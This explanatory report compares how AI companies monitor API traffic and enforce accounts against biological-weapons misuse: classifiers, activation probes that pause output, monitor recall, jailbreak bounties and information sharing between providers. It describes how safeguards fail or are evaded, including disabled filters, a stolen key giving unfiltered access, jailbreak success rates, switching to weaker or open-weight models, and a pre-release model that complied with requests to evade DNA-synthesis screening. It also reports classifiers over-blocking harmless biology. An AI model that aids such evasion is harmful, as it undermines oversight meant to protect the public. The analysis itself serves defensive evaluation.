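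Anthropic sensibly tests the monitor on traffic from the bug bounty, where it knows that people are trying to break the safeguards, and checks whether the monitor detects them. It has not published the monitor's recall.

The classifiers and the later review can fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that supplied them could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. The internal setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flagged exchanges, so reviewers had none to examine.

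Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything those people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

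The search worked because the raw transcripts still existed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that "other, similar issues" remain undiscovered. The second conclusion deserves weight because relying on several layers of defence means assuming that they fail separately, and here one setting disabled two of them for eleven months.

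### Finding jailbreaks and repairing them

Offline monitoring can find only jailbreaks that someone has used on Claude. To learn about others, Anthropic pays people to report them. When it activated ASL-3, its bug bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with higher rewards for methods that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic planned to compare these rewards with what jailbreaks sell for elsewhere, since a finder might otherwise sell one to someone who would misuse it.

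It also hires threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. A classifier cannot detect either, because nobody has sent Claude anything yet.

Stolen keys matter most when they belong to customers with exemptions. Anthropic lets some manually vetted organisations use models without certain classifier blocks. It relies instead on continued monitoring of their use, security requirements and the right to switch the classifiers back on. In 2026, according to The Next Web, a few contractors obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access to the model within 90 minutes.

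When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

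After the repair, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks more harmless training examples would fix this. Without them, each round of repairs could lead the classifier to wrongly block biologists a little more often. The attack figures may overstate how well the method works, because both halves of the data came from the same exercise, and a new attacker might try something that no one in it did. Anthropic expects some attacks to need new kinds of defence that take weeks or months to build.

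With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 100-day project, that could still mean 10 to 20 days of access, enough time for dozens of questions. The estimate is more reassuring if each question depends on the result of the previous experiment, because an attacker then cannot ask them all on the days when a jailbreak works.

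Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find a jailbreak alone and keep it, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists. This seems right for a novice, but the four winners of the public challenge show that skilled people can find one in a week or two of full-time work.

### What Claude blocks in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, uses the label CB-1 for models that could significantly help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as CB-1 and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

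Anthropic changed the definition of the higher level during 2026. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons, and that Anthropic accepts its models may already give significant help to relevant attackers. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder to say that the models fell below the threshold.

Anthropic has tightened its safeguards without waiting for CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block help with dual-use biological research as well as with known weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits access to organisations the company has vetted. The Opus models have narrower safeguards. This arrangement still held in November 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

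Fable's classifiers were originally much broader. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology so that it could release the model for other work. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that the classifiers, which also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, so nearly one session in 20 could have been interrupted. The refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was far lower, at 0.05%, though the comparison is rough because that figure measures traffic rather than sessions. A classifier can have very few false alarms when its target is narrow, but better engineering could not keep virologists from being blocked once Anthropic had decided to block ordinary virology as well.

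*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company loosened those safeguards that August. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the classifier stopped about 85% fewer biology requests. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic admits that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research.

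Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. The August change narrowed this margin. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" stops harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how much more harmful content the change let through, which would be useful to compare with the 85%.

### What an API customer sees

When a classifier stops a biology request to Fable 5.2, Opus 5, an older and less capable model, usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Claude's apps make this switch automatically but API customers have to configure it themselves.

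A developer who has not done so presumably gets a refusal. Since the Claude 4 models, when a classifier cuts off an answer, Anthropic's API has returned the stop reason "refusal", and the app has to decide what to tell its user. In the tutoring app imagined earlier, a student might see an answer from Opus 5, a partial answer from Fable or a generic error, depending on what the developer built.

The switch penalizes harmless users much less than a refusal would, since they still get a good answer. Its value against attackers depends on how much weaker the second model is. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable's level of biological capability and cannot help a malicious user as much. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic measured 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Judged by that test alone, the switch would remove almost no capability. The gap may well be wider on long research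 projects, which short questions cannot measure, and Opus 5's own safeguards still apply.

### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic's ASL-3 reports set no fixed steps between a blocked answer and the loss of an account, whereas OpenAI gives developers a warning and seven days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the best guide to what Anthropic does, and it presents five biological cases. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, so they don't show how common such cases are. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases meant harm.

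The first case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application that someone had asked Claude to help with. The proposed work would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better resist immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

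Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform's customers kept using Claude, and the chikungunya research continued, with Claude helping to edit its write-ups. As with OpenAI's ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, closing an account did not keep the person out. The classifiers probably did more good than the bans because they applied to requests from any account, though they evidently let the editing through.

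In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them with Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifiers on its better models had forced the researcher to use weaker ones, and it judged the help to be mostly clerical. That is a reasonable reading, but the case also suggests a weakness in the slower layers of monitoring, which are meant to catch long, persistent use, because this user was apparently able to continue for weeks.

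The third case is relevant to the switch from Fable to Opus 5. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it.

In a fourth case, which involved venoms, Anthropic's stated reason for the ban was that Claude had been used from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than intent. It is unclear what Anthropic would have done about the same work from a university in a country it serves, where the researcher would have broken no access rule and could offer a plausible medical purpose.

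### Anthropic's evidence beside OpenAI's

OpenAI has published more about how accurately its monitor judges hard cases and what named outside testers achieved against its safeguards. Anthropic reports block rates without a comparable precision figure. But Anthropic's researchers measured added refusals on real traffic, which OpenAI has not done, and timed how long it took to find a universal jailbreak and how quickly they could train a fix. Anthropic has also described real biological cases in some detail, including a banned operator who returned, whereas OpenAI's main evidence that bans work is a two-day drill with its own red-teamers. Neither company has published a recall figure for its slower review of accounts and past traffic, though both depend on that review to catch the patient attacker they consider most likely.

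## GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra: pausing output mid-stream and treating risky accounts more strictly

During 2026, OpenAI began using signals from inside the model to pause harmful answers part-way through. It also set out several responses to the accounts that asked for them, ranging between leaving an account alone and banning it. These changes came with the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

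### API safeguards in the GPT-5.5 card

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April and added more information about API safeguards a day later. The material for API customers is mostly about cybersecurity. If an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it more closely and respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI also arranged with customers who do a lot of security work either to keep content flagged as severely risky or to share information about threats.

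Persistent expert red-teamers could get harmful biological help from the model itself, but the second-stage monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI says the final system blocked all the severe jailbreaks the company had verified. It covers biology in only a few sentences and doesn't give the number of testers, hours or jailbreaks, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 results, which included all three. By July, OpenAI had applied the same list of account responses to biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

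### How an answer pauses

A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about what it is processing. An activation classifier is a small detector trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to come before harmful content. OpenAI first used these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra.

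OpenAI's system can pause an answer while it is streaming, such as a reply to a user who asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text while a separate check examines the content. The answer ends if the check finds the content harmful and resumes otherwise. OpenAI also passes worrying conversations to its safety reasoner, the 2026 successor to the reasoning monitor in ChatGPT agent.

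With GPT-5, OpenAI could either withhold a whole answer until a slow monitor had finished or release text while the monitor was still checking it. Pausing output mid-stream avoids most of this trade-off. The activation classifier only has to be fast, because the slower check makes the decision while output is paused. OpenAI can therefore let the classifier react to fairly weak signs.

Checking only the answers that the classifier pauses is attractive because it delays and blocks few harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose the check takes four seconds and the classifier wrongly pauses 2% of harmless answers. Harmless answers then arrive 0.08 seconds late on average, compared with four seconds if OpenAI held back every answer for the same check. If the check wrongly rejects one in 20 of the harmless answers it examines, the system blocks only one harmless answer in 1,000.

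OpenAI has not published how much text typically reaches the user before a pause.

A pause is also more disruptive when the model is working as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. The warning concerned false alarms about cyber misuse and unauthorised behaviour, but a false alarm from a biology classifier would be just as disruptive to a biologist who had left an agent analysing data overnight.

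### Why each model needs its own detector

A text classifier can be used on any model's output, which let OpenAI reuse ChatGPT agent's monitors for GPT-5. An activation classifier is harder to transfer because each model develops its own way of representing information during training. Two models might write the same sentence about cell culture with completely different internal activations, so a classifier trained on Sol would work poorly on Terra.

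OpenAI therefore trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model. It can presumably run the same labelled conversations through a new model and record the new activations, so it needn't collect every example again. But it has to repeat the training and testing, and good results on one model are weak evidence that the classifiers will work on the next. OpenAI released new models in September, October and November, so it has to repeat this work often.

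Besides giving an earlier warning, the extra work of monitoring a model's activations could help catch harmful answers that look harmless as text. A text classifier has to infer what a passage is about from its words, while the model writing the passage may represent this more directly. Reading the activations also takes little extra compute, since the model has to produce them anyway.

OpenAI also uses both kinds of detector in the first stage of its monitor. For Sol and Terra, topical classifiers that read activations run alongside an updated version of the older topical classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. In 2025, the topical classifier missed 4% of biology-related items. If two classifiers each missed that share and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about one item in 625. Their misses are probably related, so the real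 gain is likely smaller. OpenAI reports scores for the combined system but not for the activation classifiers alone.

The coverage has gaps. OpenAI uses the mid-stream pause only for "higher risk use cases", which it does not define. GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models, launched without activation classifiers even though OpenAI rates it High in biology. GPT-6 Luna, released in September, has the same safeguards. Both models still have the two-stage monitor, but someone who keeps getting blocked on a strong model may switch to a weaker one, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's case report apparently did.

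### What the monitor catches

The safety reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's openly released model for sorting text according to a written policy. The reasoner assigns each response to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy and blocks responses in the high-risk categories. It is stricter than the responding model's own training. For example, it can restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing a toxin or scaling up a restricted process. Organisations with trusted access can still get some of this help.

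For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the whole system on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. The system's recall in biology was 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's output. Overall recall in cybersecurity was 80.6%. The biology result isn't directly comparable with the reasoning monitor's 83.8% in 2025, because that test covered only the second stage and used different examples.

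If "overall" means that the system caught the prompt, the output or both, the figures also reveal how far its mistakes coincide. With unrelated misses, the two checks together should have caught

1 − (0.123 × 0.103) ≈ 98.7%

of harmful conversations. In fact they missed 5.2%, about four times as many as this predicts. So when a harmful question gets past the monitor, the answer to it is more likely than usual to get past as well. This is a good reason for adding a detector that works differently, and perhaps the best argument for activation classifiers.

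OpenAI does not report the system's precision, so its effect on harmless biology requests is unknown. OpenAI does report that the safeguards caught 93.5% of red-teamers' key prompts in an early test. The test used tasks based on novel threats, the kind OpenAI's Critical level covers. Astra uses the same monitor design as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says the two models' reasoning monitors perform comparably.

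### Responses short of a ban

If an account reaches a biological risk threshold while using Astra, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, manual review. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent or escalation towards harm, such as repeated attempts to get actionable help that its policy forbids. Dual-use questions alone do not necessarily lead to action.

OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter blocking configuration, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or restrict use of its most advanced biological capabilities. In more worrying cases, it can suspend or ban the account. It does not promise to try the milder measures first, and its thresholds vary between products.

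These intermediate steps improve on the process in OpenAI's developer guide, where an end user can go from a delayed answer to a block that OpenAI cannot lift. If a virologist's ordinary questions keep triggering the monitor, OpenAI can leave the account open and use a stricter configuration to withhold the riskiest practical help.

The invitation to apply for trusted access also works as a test, because a university virologist may pass the vetting while someone planning an attack from home probably could not. But OpenAI offers its biology programme to organisations, so a student or independent researcher with harmless intentions may also fail if they have no organisation to apply through.

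Deeper automated review could make the human workload manageable. In the earlier example of a million biology conversations, the monitor raised 9,999 false flags and 84 correct ones, which would take one person about 42 weeks to read. A second automated review that cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones would leave about 580 conversations, which one person could read in less than two and a half weeks. OpenAI has not published how well its deeper review performs.

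The milder measures can also fail, because an attacker who notices that the model's answers have suddenly become more cautious may guess the reason and open a new account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a new account after a ban.

The developer guide does not list a stricter configuration among the measures for an individual identifier, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can apply one to a single student in a tutoring app built on the API. If OpenAI had to apply it to the whole app, every student would get more cautious biology answers, but that would still be much better than losing the tutor.

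### A second boundary inside the model

OpenAI can also switch on stricter refusal behaviour in Astra itself in high-risk settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as a response to users flagged as potentially high risk. While an outside monitor can only pass or block what the model has written, the stricter behaviour lets the model write a different answer. For example, Astra might explain why infected cells die without helping to fix the experiment.

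OpenAI says that it applies a stricter boundary in cybersecurity to accounts it considers higher risk. For biology, it says only that the boundary "can be enabled", without specifying how often this happens or who decides.

At this safer boundary, Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion, so about 98 in 100 of its responses stayed within the stricter rules. The score is hard to compare with Astra's results at the normal boundary, because the stricter rules cover more dual-use questions. It also doesn't count unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1.000. OpenAI gives no rate of unnecessary refusals at the safer boundary, and that rate matters a great deal if most flagged users are harmless.

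OpenAI does report both sides for the normal boundary. These scores are for the models alone, without monitors:

| Biology test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

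From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI accepted slightly less safety in exchange for far fewer unnecessary refusals. Astra was much safer, with little apparent downside. Unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

Laboratory scientists may be affected at a higher rate than 2.2%. TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's capability tests, has 156 questions about mistakes in protocols that PhD scientists had used in their own laboratories. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if its refusals count as correct answers, so it must have refused at least 15% of the questions, fully or in part. Some of those refusals may be justified, since the protocols include virology, but working biologists ask questions like these.

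### Resisting jailbreaks written for older models

Astra on its own resisted 98.2% of severe biology jailbreak prompts, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement was probably smaller than this gap. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models, including its automated red-teamer GPT-Red, which it had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. The prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Its score doesn't mean that nine in ten ordinary jailbreak attempts succeeded against Sol, especially as the test left out the monitors.

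Astra also had an advantage because it was trained against some of the same attackers. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data, so the result is reasonable evidence that Astra learned something general about jailbreaks. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and a real attacker would change approach after seeing how Astra responded.

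A high score also offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.8% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 38 attempts. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, though the test did not include the monitors that might have flagged the attacker.

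Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards running, and could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden content a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. OpenAI names the benchmark it uses to measure that degradation in cybersecurity but doesn't name one for biology, so the result is easier to interpret for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

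The result is still encouraging, given that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. The biology safeguards use the same monitor design, although the monitor's recall was considerably higher for biology.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio tested Astra with BioTIER, a set of hazardous biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. In the results OpenAI published, the safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the hazardous requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra therefore let through about half as many hazardous requests as Sol but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

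The comparison with Sol may not be like for like. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI had switched off its API-level biology filters during the assessment. If the 66.2% comes from that assessment, some of Astra's improvement is due to having the filters on.

The 82.9% is also much lower than the 99.8% that Astra achieved on OpenAI's own severe requests with no monitors. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's policy allows some requests that SecureBio wants refused. BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if a jury of models judges that it has no real substance, so the other 17.1% of requests did get substantive answers. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that such answers can vary considerably in risk.

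If the BioTIER rates held for the million biology conversations in the earlier example, Astra would stop about 17 more of the 100 harmful conversations than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. Ordinary biology questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than test questions, so the real increase in refusals should be smaller, but a loss of under four percentage points on a benchmark can still affect many people.

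OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a later test in which SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. With the biology classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused every one. The system blocked them all when the production safeguards were on.

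SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. The updated model refused every request even with the classifiers off. The classifiers would have blocked an ordinary customer even without the update, but SecureBio points out that a jailbreak can get past them and that OpenAI may switch them off for customers with trusted access. For those customers, the model's own refusals may be the only thing that stops a harmful answer in real time.

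## Google and Microsoft: general abuse monitoring, and users who change provider

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish procedures written for biological misuse. Google, which sells its Gemini models through an API, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, mostly describe one process for all kinds of abuse. A developer goes through much the same steps whether their app attracts someone trying to grow a dangerous virus or produces harassment.

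### From a flag to a closed account

Google's software scans Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content", according to Google's *Additional usage policies*. If a developer's project keeps showing suspicious activity, authorised staff may read the flagged prompts or answers and confirm or correct the software's classification. Google also looks for attempts to get around its safety protections, which are a form of misuse under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

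Google keeps prompts, the context sent with them and the model's output for 55 days. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks, or 56 days, so Google's records would cover almost all of a project that long. In a longer project, Google would delete the earliest prompts before the user sent the last ones. Google does not say whether it keeps records of flags for longer.

If Google finds a problem, it may email the developer to ask what the project is for and how to bring it within the rules. It may also limit the developer's use of the API or suspend access temporarily. As a last resort, it may permanently close the developer's access to the API and to other Google services. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, another version of the policy, adds that a notice of suspension or closure will include a link for appeals.

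The email is a sensible first step in biology because a vaccine company can explain its work before it loses anything, though a dishonest developer can invent an explanation. Closing an account could be very harsh on a small company that also keeps its email and files with Google.

All these measures apply to the developer. Google could limit or suspend the whole tutoring app from the earlier example, but its policy includes no way to block only the student who keeps asking about a virus.

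### What Google adds for biology

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026, sets capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. At a "critical" level, a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The Decoder reported that Google said in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached an early warning threshold for the first of these levels, at which a model could significantly help people with few resources who want weapons of mass destruction. Google took precautions while it continued evaluating the model.

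Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that Google had not yet reached the critical level. She told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model that reached that level without appropriate safeguards.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on its new flagship model, covers safeguards that operate while the model answers, enforcement against accounts after launch, and tests of how well the safeguards resist chemical and biological jailbreaks. The report has about 12 pages on what Argon can do in these fields, including tests by outsiders, but less than one on monitoring and account enforcement after launch. A company can test a model's abilities before release far more easily than it can test account enforcement, but a patient attacker would have to get past that enforcement.

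Google also uses activation classifiers, which it calls probes, in Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge text, gave the best accuracy while using little compute. This resembles the staged systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers tested the method on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, so their results are weak evidence about biology or about Argon.

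### How Microsoft looks for patterns

On Azure, classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful text or images and assign a severity level to what they find. A second system looks for patterns across a customer's traffic. Microsoft says this system considers factors such as the frequency and severity of harmful content. A customer could therefore attract attention with a few severe flags or many mild ones.

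This probably works better for abuse that is obvious from the wording. A question about why infected cells keep dying contains no harmful language, and its severity depends on which virus the person is growing and why.

Microsoft can review flagged material automatically and then bring in a person for what it calls "an extra judgment". Only authorised employees can read the material, and they need a manager's approval and must use secure workstations. If the customer runs the service in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

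Customers can apply to Microsoft for modified abuse monitoring, and Microsoft does no human review for those it approves. A hospital or drug company may have good reasons to keep Microsoft's staff from reading its prompts. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. The loss of accuracy is probably greater in biology than in most subjects, because so many flags need an expert's judgement.

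### Who enforces the rules on a resold model

Developers can also buy one company's model through another company. Google Cloud, for example, sells Claude and OpenAI's GPT models alongside Gemini. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes three levels of monitoring, which the table compares with monitoring on the Gemini API.

| Service | What Google stores | For how long | Who may examine it |
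|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and output | 55 days | Google staff, if flagged |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts, after suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google staff |
| A version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cyber limits | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's software, and its staff for some customers |
| Claude Fable and Mythos; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google staff, and software run by Google and the model's developer |

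Google therefore stores more of what customers send to Claude Fable than of what they send to most of its own models. Customers with a negotiated contract, which Google calls a Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default from prompt logging for most Gemini models. Google presumably knows them better than it knows customers who signed up online, but it may know nothing about the people who use these customers' products.

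For Claude and the GPT models in the table, Google and the model's developer share the abuse monitoring. Google's staff may assess flagged prompts, contact the customer and suspend access, while Anthropic's terms govern the use of Claude. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Between August and November 2026, Google Cloud added OpenAI models to its list and stopped naming only itself as running the software that investigates this traffic.

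The stricter monitoring does not cover ordinary use of Claude Opus. When Fable's classifiers stop a biology request and Opus 5 takes over, the conversation could therefore move from a fully logged model to one without that monitoring. Anthropic's own classifiers may still check the conversation.

When developers use OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's staff do the human review, and only they can read the flagged text. The seven-day warning in OpenAI's developer guide applies to OpenAI's own API, and Microsoft may not offer the same.

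Some developers use a gateway, another company's service that connects an app to many providers' models. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that Vercel's gateway forwards a developer's safety identifiers to OpenAI's models, including those on Azure or Amazon Bedrock. It does the same for Claude, including on Google's cloud, and for models that Meta serves. If one provider fails and the gateway sends the request to another, the identifier goes with it. Gemini models do not receive identifiers.

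The developer still has to supply the identifier, and it is unclear whether Microsoft passes it on to OpenAI. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a report that uses the user identifiers in API calls to show developers which of their users have a pattern of abuse, so that they can act against individuals. On Azure, a tutoring company could therefore find its persistent offender without searching 350,000 messages, provided it had sent the identifiers and Microsoft's classifiers had recognised the questions as harmful.

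### Moving to another model

A user whom OpenAI bans can try Google the same afternoon, or download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and run it on their own computer. No API provider can then see their questions or close their account. People with some technical skill can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. This is a serious objection to relying on API monitoring, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid it.

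A defender of monitoring can reply that a block costs an attacker time, pushes them towards a weaker model and leaves evidence behind.

Changing provider delays an attacker only briefly unless they also need a new jailbreak. They may need one, because a method that works against Claude may fail against Gemini, and the winners of Anthropic's public challenge took days of work to find theirs. An attacker can avoid this work by using an open-weight model. Setting up a large one takes money and some skill with computers, but a beginner in biology may well have both.

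Whether the attacker ends up with a much weaker model depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The gap has generally been months rather than years. For example, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemma 4, part of a family of "lightweight" open models, to April 2026 and the card for Gemini 4 Argon to October.

Suppose the gap in biology is a full year, though it is probably shorter. An attacker could then download a model about as good as GPT-5. That model would score about 16 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but still nearly twice the human experts' average.

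The defender's best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage. If models of that generation give beginners little practical help, forcing an attacker to use one has some value. That value is much smaller if Astra would not have helped a beginner in the laboratory either, or if the trial failed to detect real help from the older models.

This kind of protection is also temporary. If the gap stayed at one year, whatever Astra could teach a novice in September 2026 would be available without monitoring in September 2027. API monitoring would then delay misuse of that capability by a year, or less if someone found a way around it. A year could be valuable if governments and scientists used it to prepare. Google told Axios that it had built more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers over the previous year,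 and that it was giving trusted partners wider access to its models. That is a reasonable way to use the time, though a list of partnerships is little evidence of how much safer anyone is.

The evidence an attacker leaves outlasts the delay if the company preserves it. Someone who tries the strongest model first may leave weeks of questions, a payment record and perhaps a copy of a passport. But an attacker who starts with an open-weight model leaves none of this with an API provider. The reply therefore holds fairly well for an impatient novice who wants the best available help, but poorly for someone who plans from the start to avoid being watched.

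### What providers tell one another

OpenAI's records of a user can help Google recognise that person only if OpenAI shares them. The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that the forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The members signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to biological weapons. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement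 to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology.

Companies can share a jailbreak and repair their safeguards without identifying any user. Sharing information about banned users is more sensitive, and the Frontier Model Forum has not announced a common list of them. The nearest thing to one is described in its *Privacy Notice*, which says that most of the shared information is technical, but that "in limited circumstances" it may include online identifiers, prompts, model output and the times of suspected misuse. That would be enough for one company to warn another about a particular account. The notice does not show how often this happens or whether any case has concerned biology.

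Companies do sometimes warn one another, as Anthropic did about the networks that resold Claude. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary for business readers that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share intelligence on Chinese developers who were copying their models in violation of the companies' terms. This secondhand account suggests the companies can share such information when their commercial interests are at stake.

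Even a company willing to share information may struggle to identify an API user to its competitors, because it may know the user only by a code. Vercel sends the same code to each provider, so two providers could match a person who used one app through Vercel's gateway. The code would probably change if the person moved to a different app. The Forum's agreement also doesn't cover companies that have not joined, including the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

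Legal worries may also hold companies back. In an issue brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. Users also need protection from mistaken bans. The three-flag rule in the earlier example picked out far more virologists than attackers. If one company banned them all and the other five copied its decision, the virologists would lose access to every major American provider represented in the Forum. A company that receives a warning should review the person's account and ban them only if its own evidence supports that.

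## Detecting patterns when customers' data is not kept

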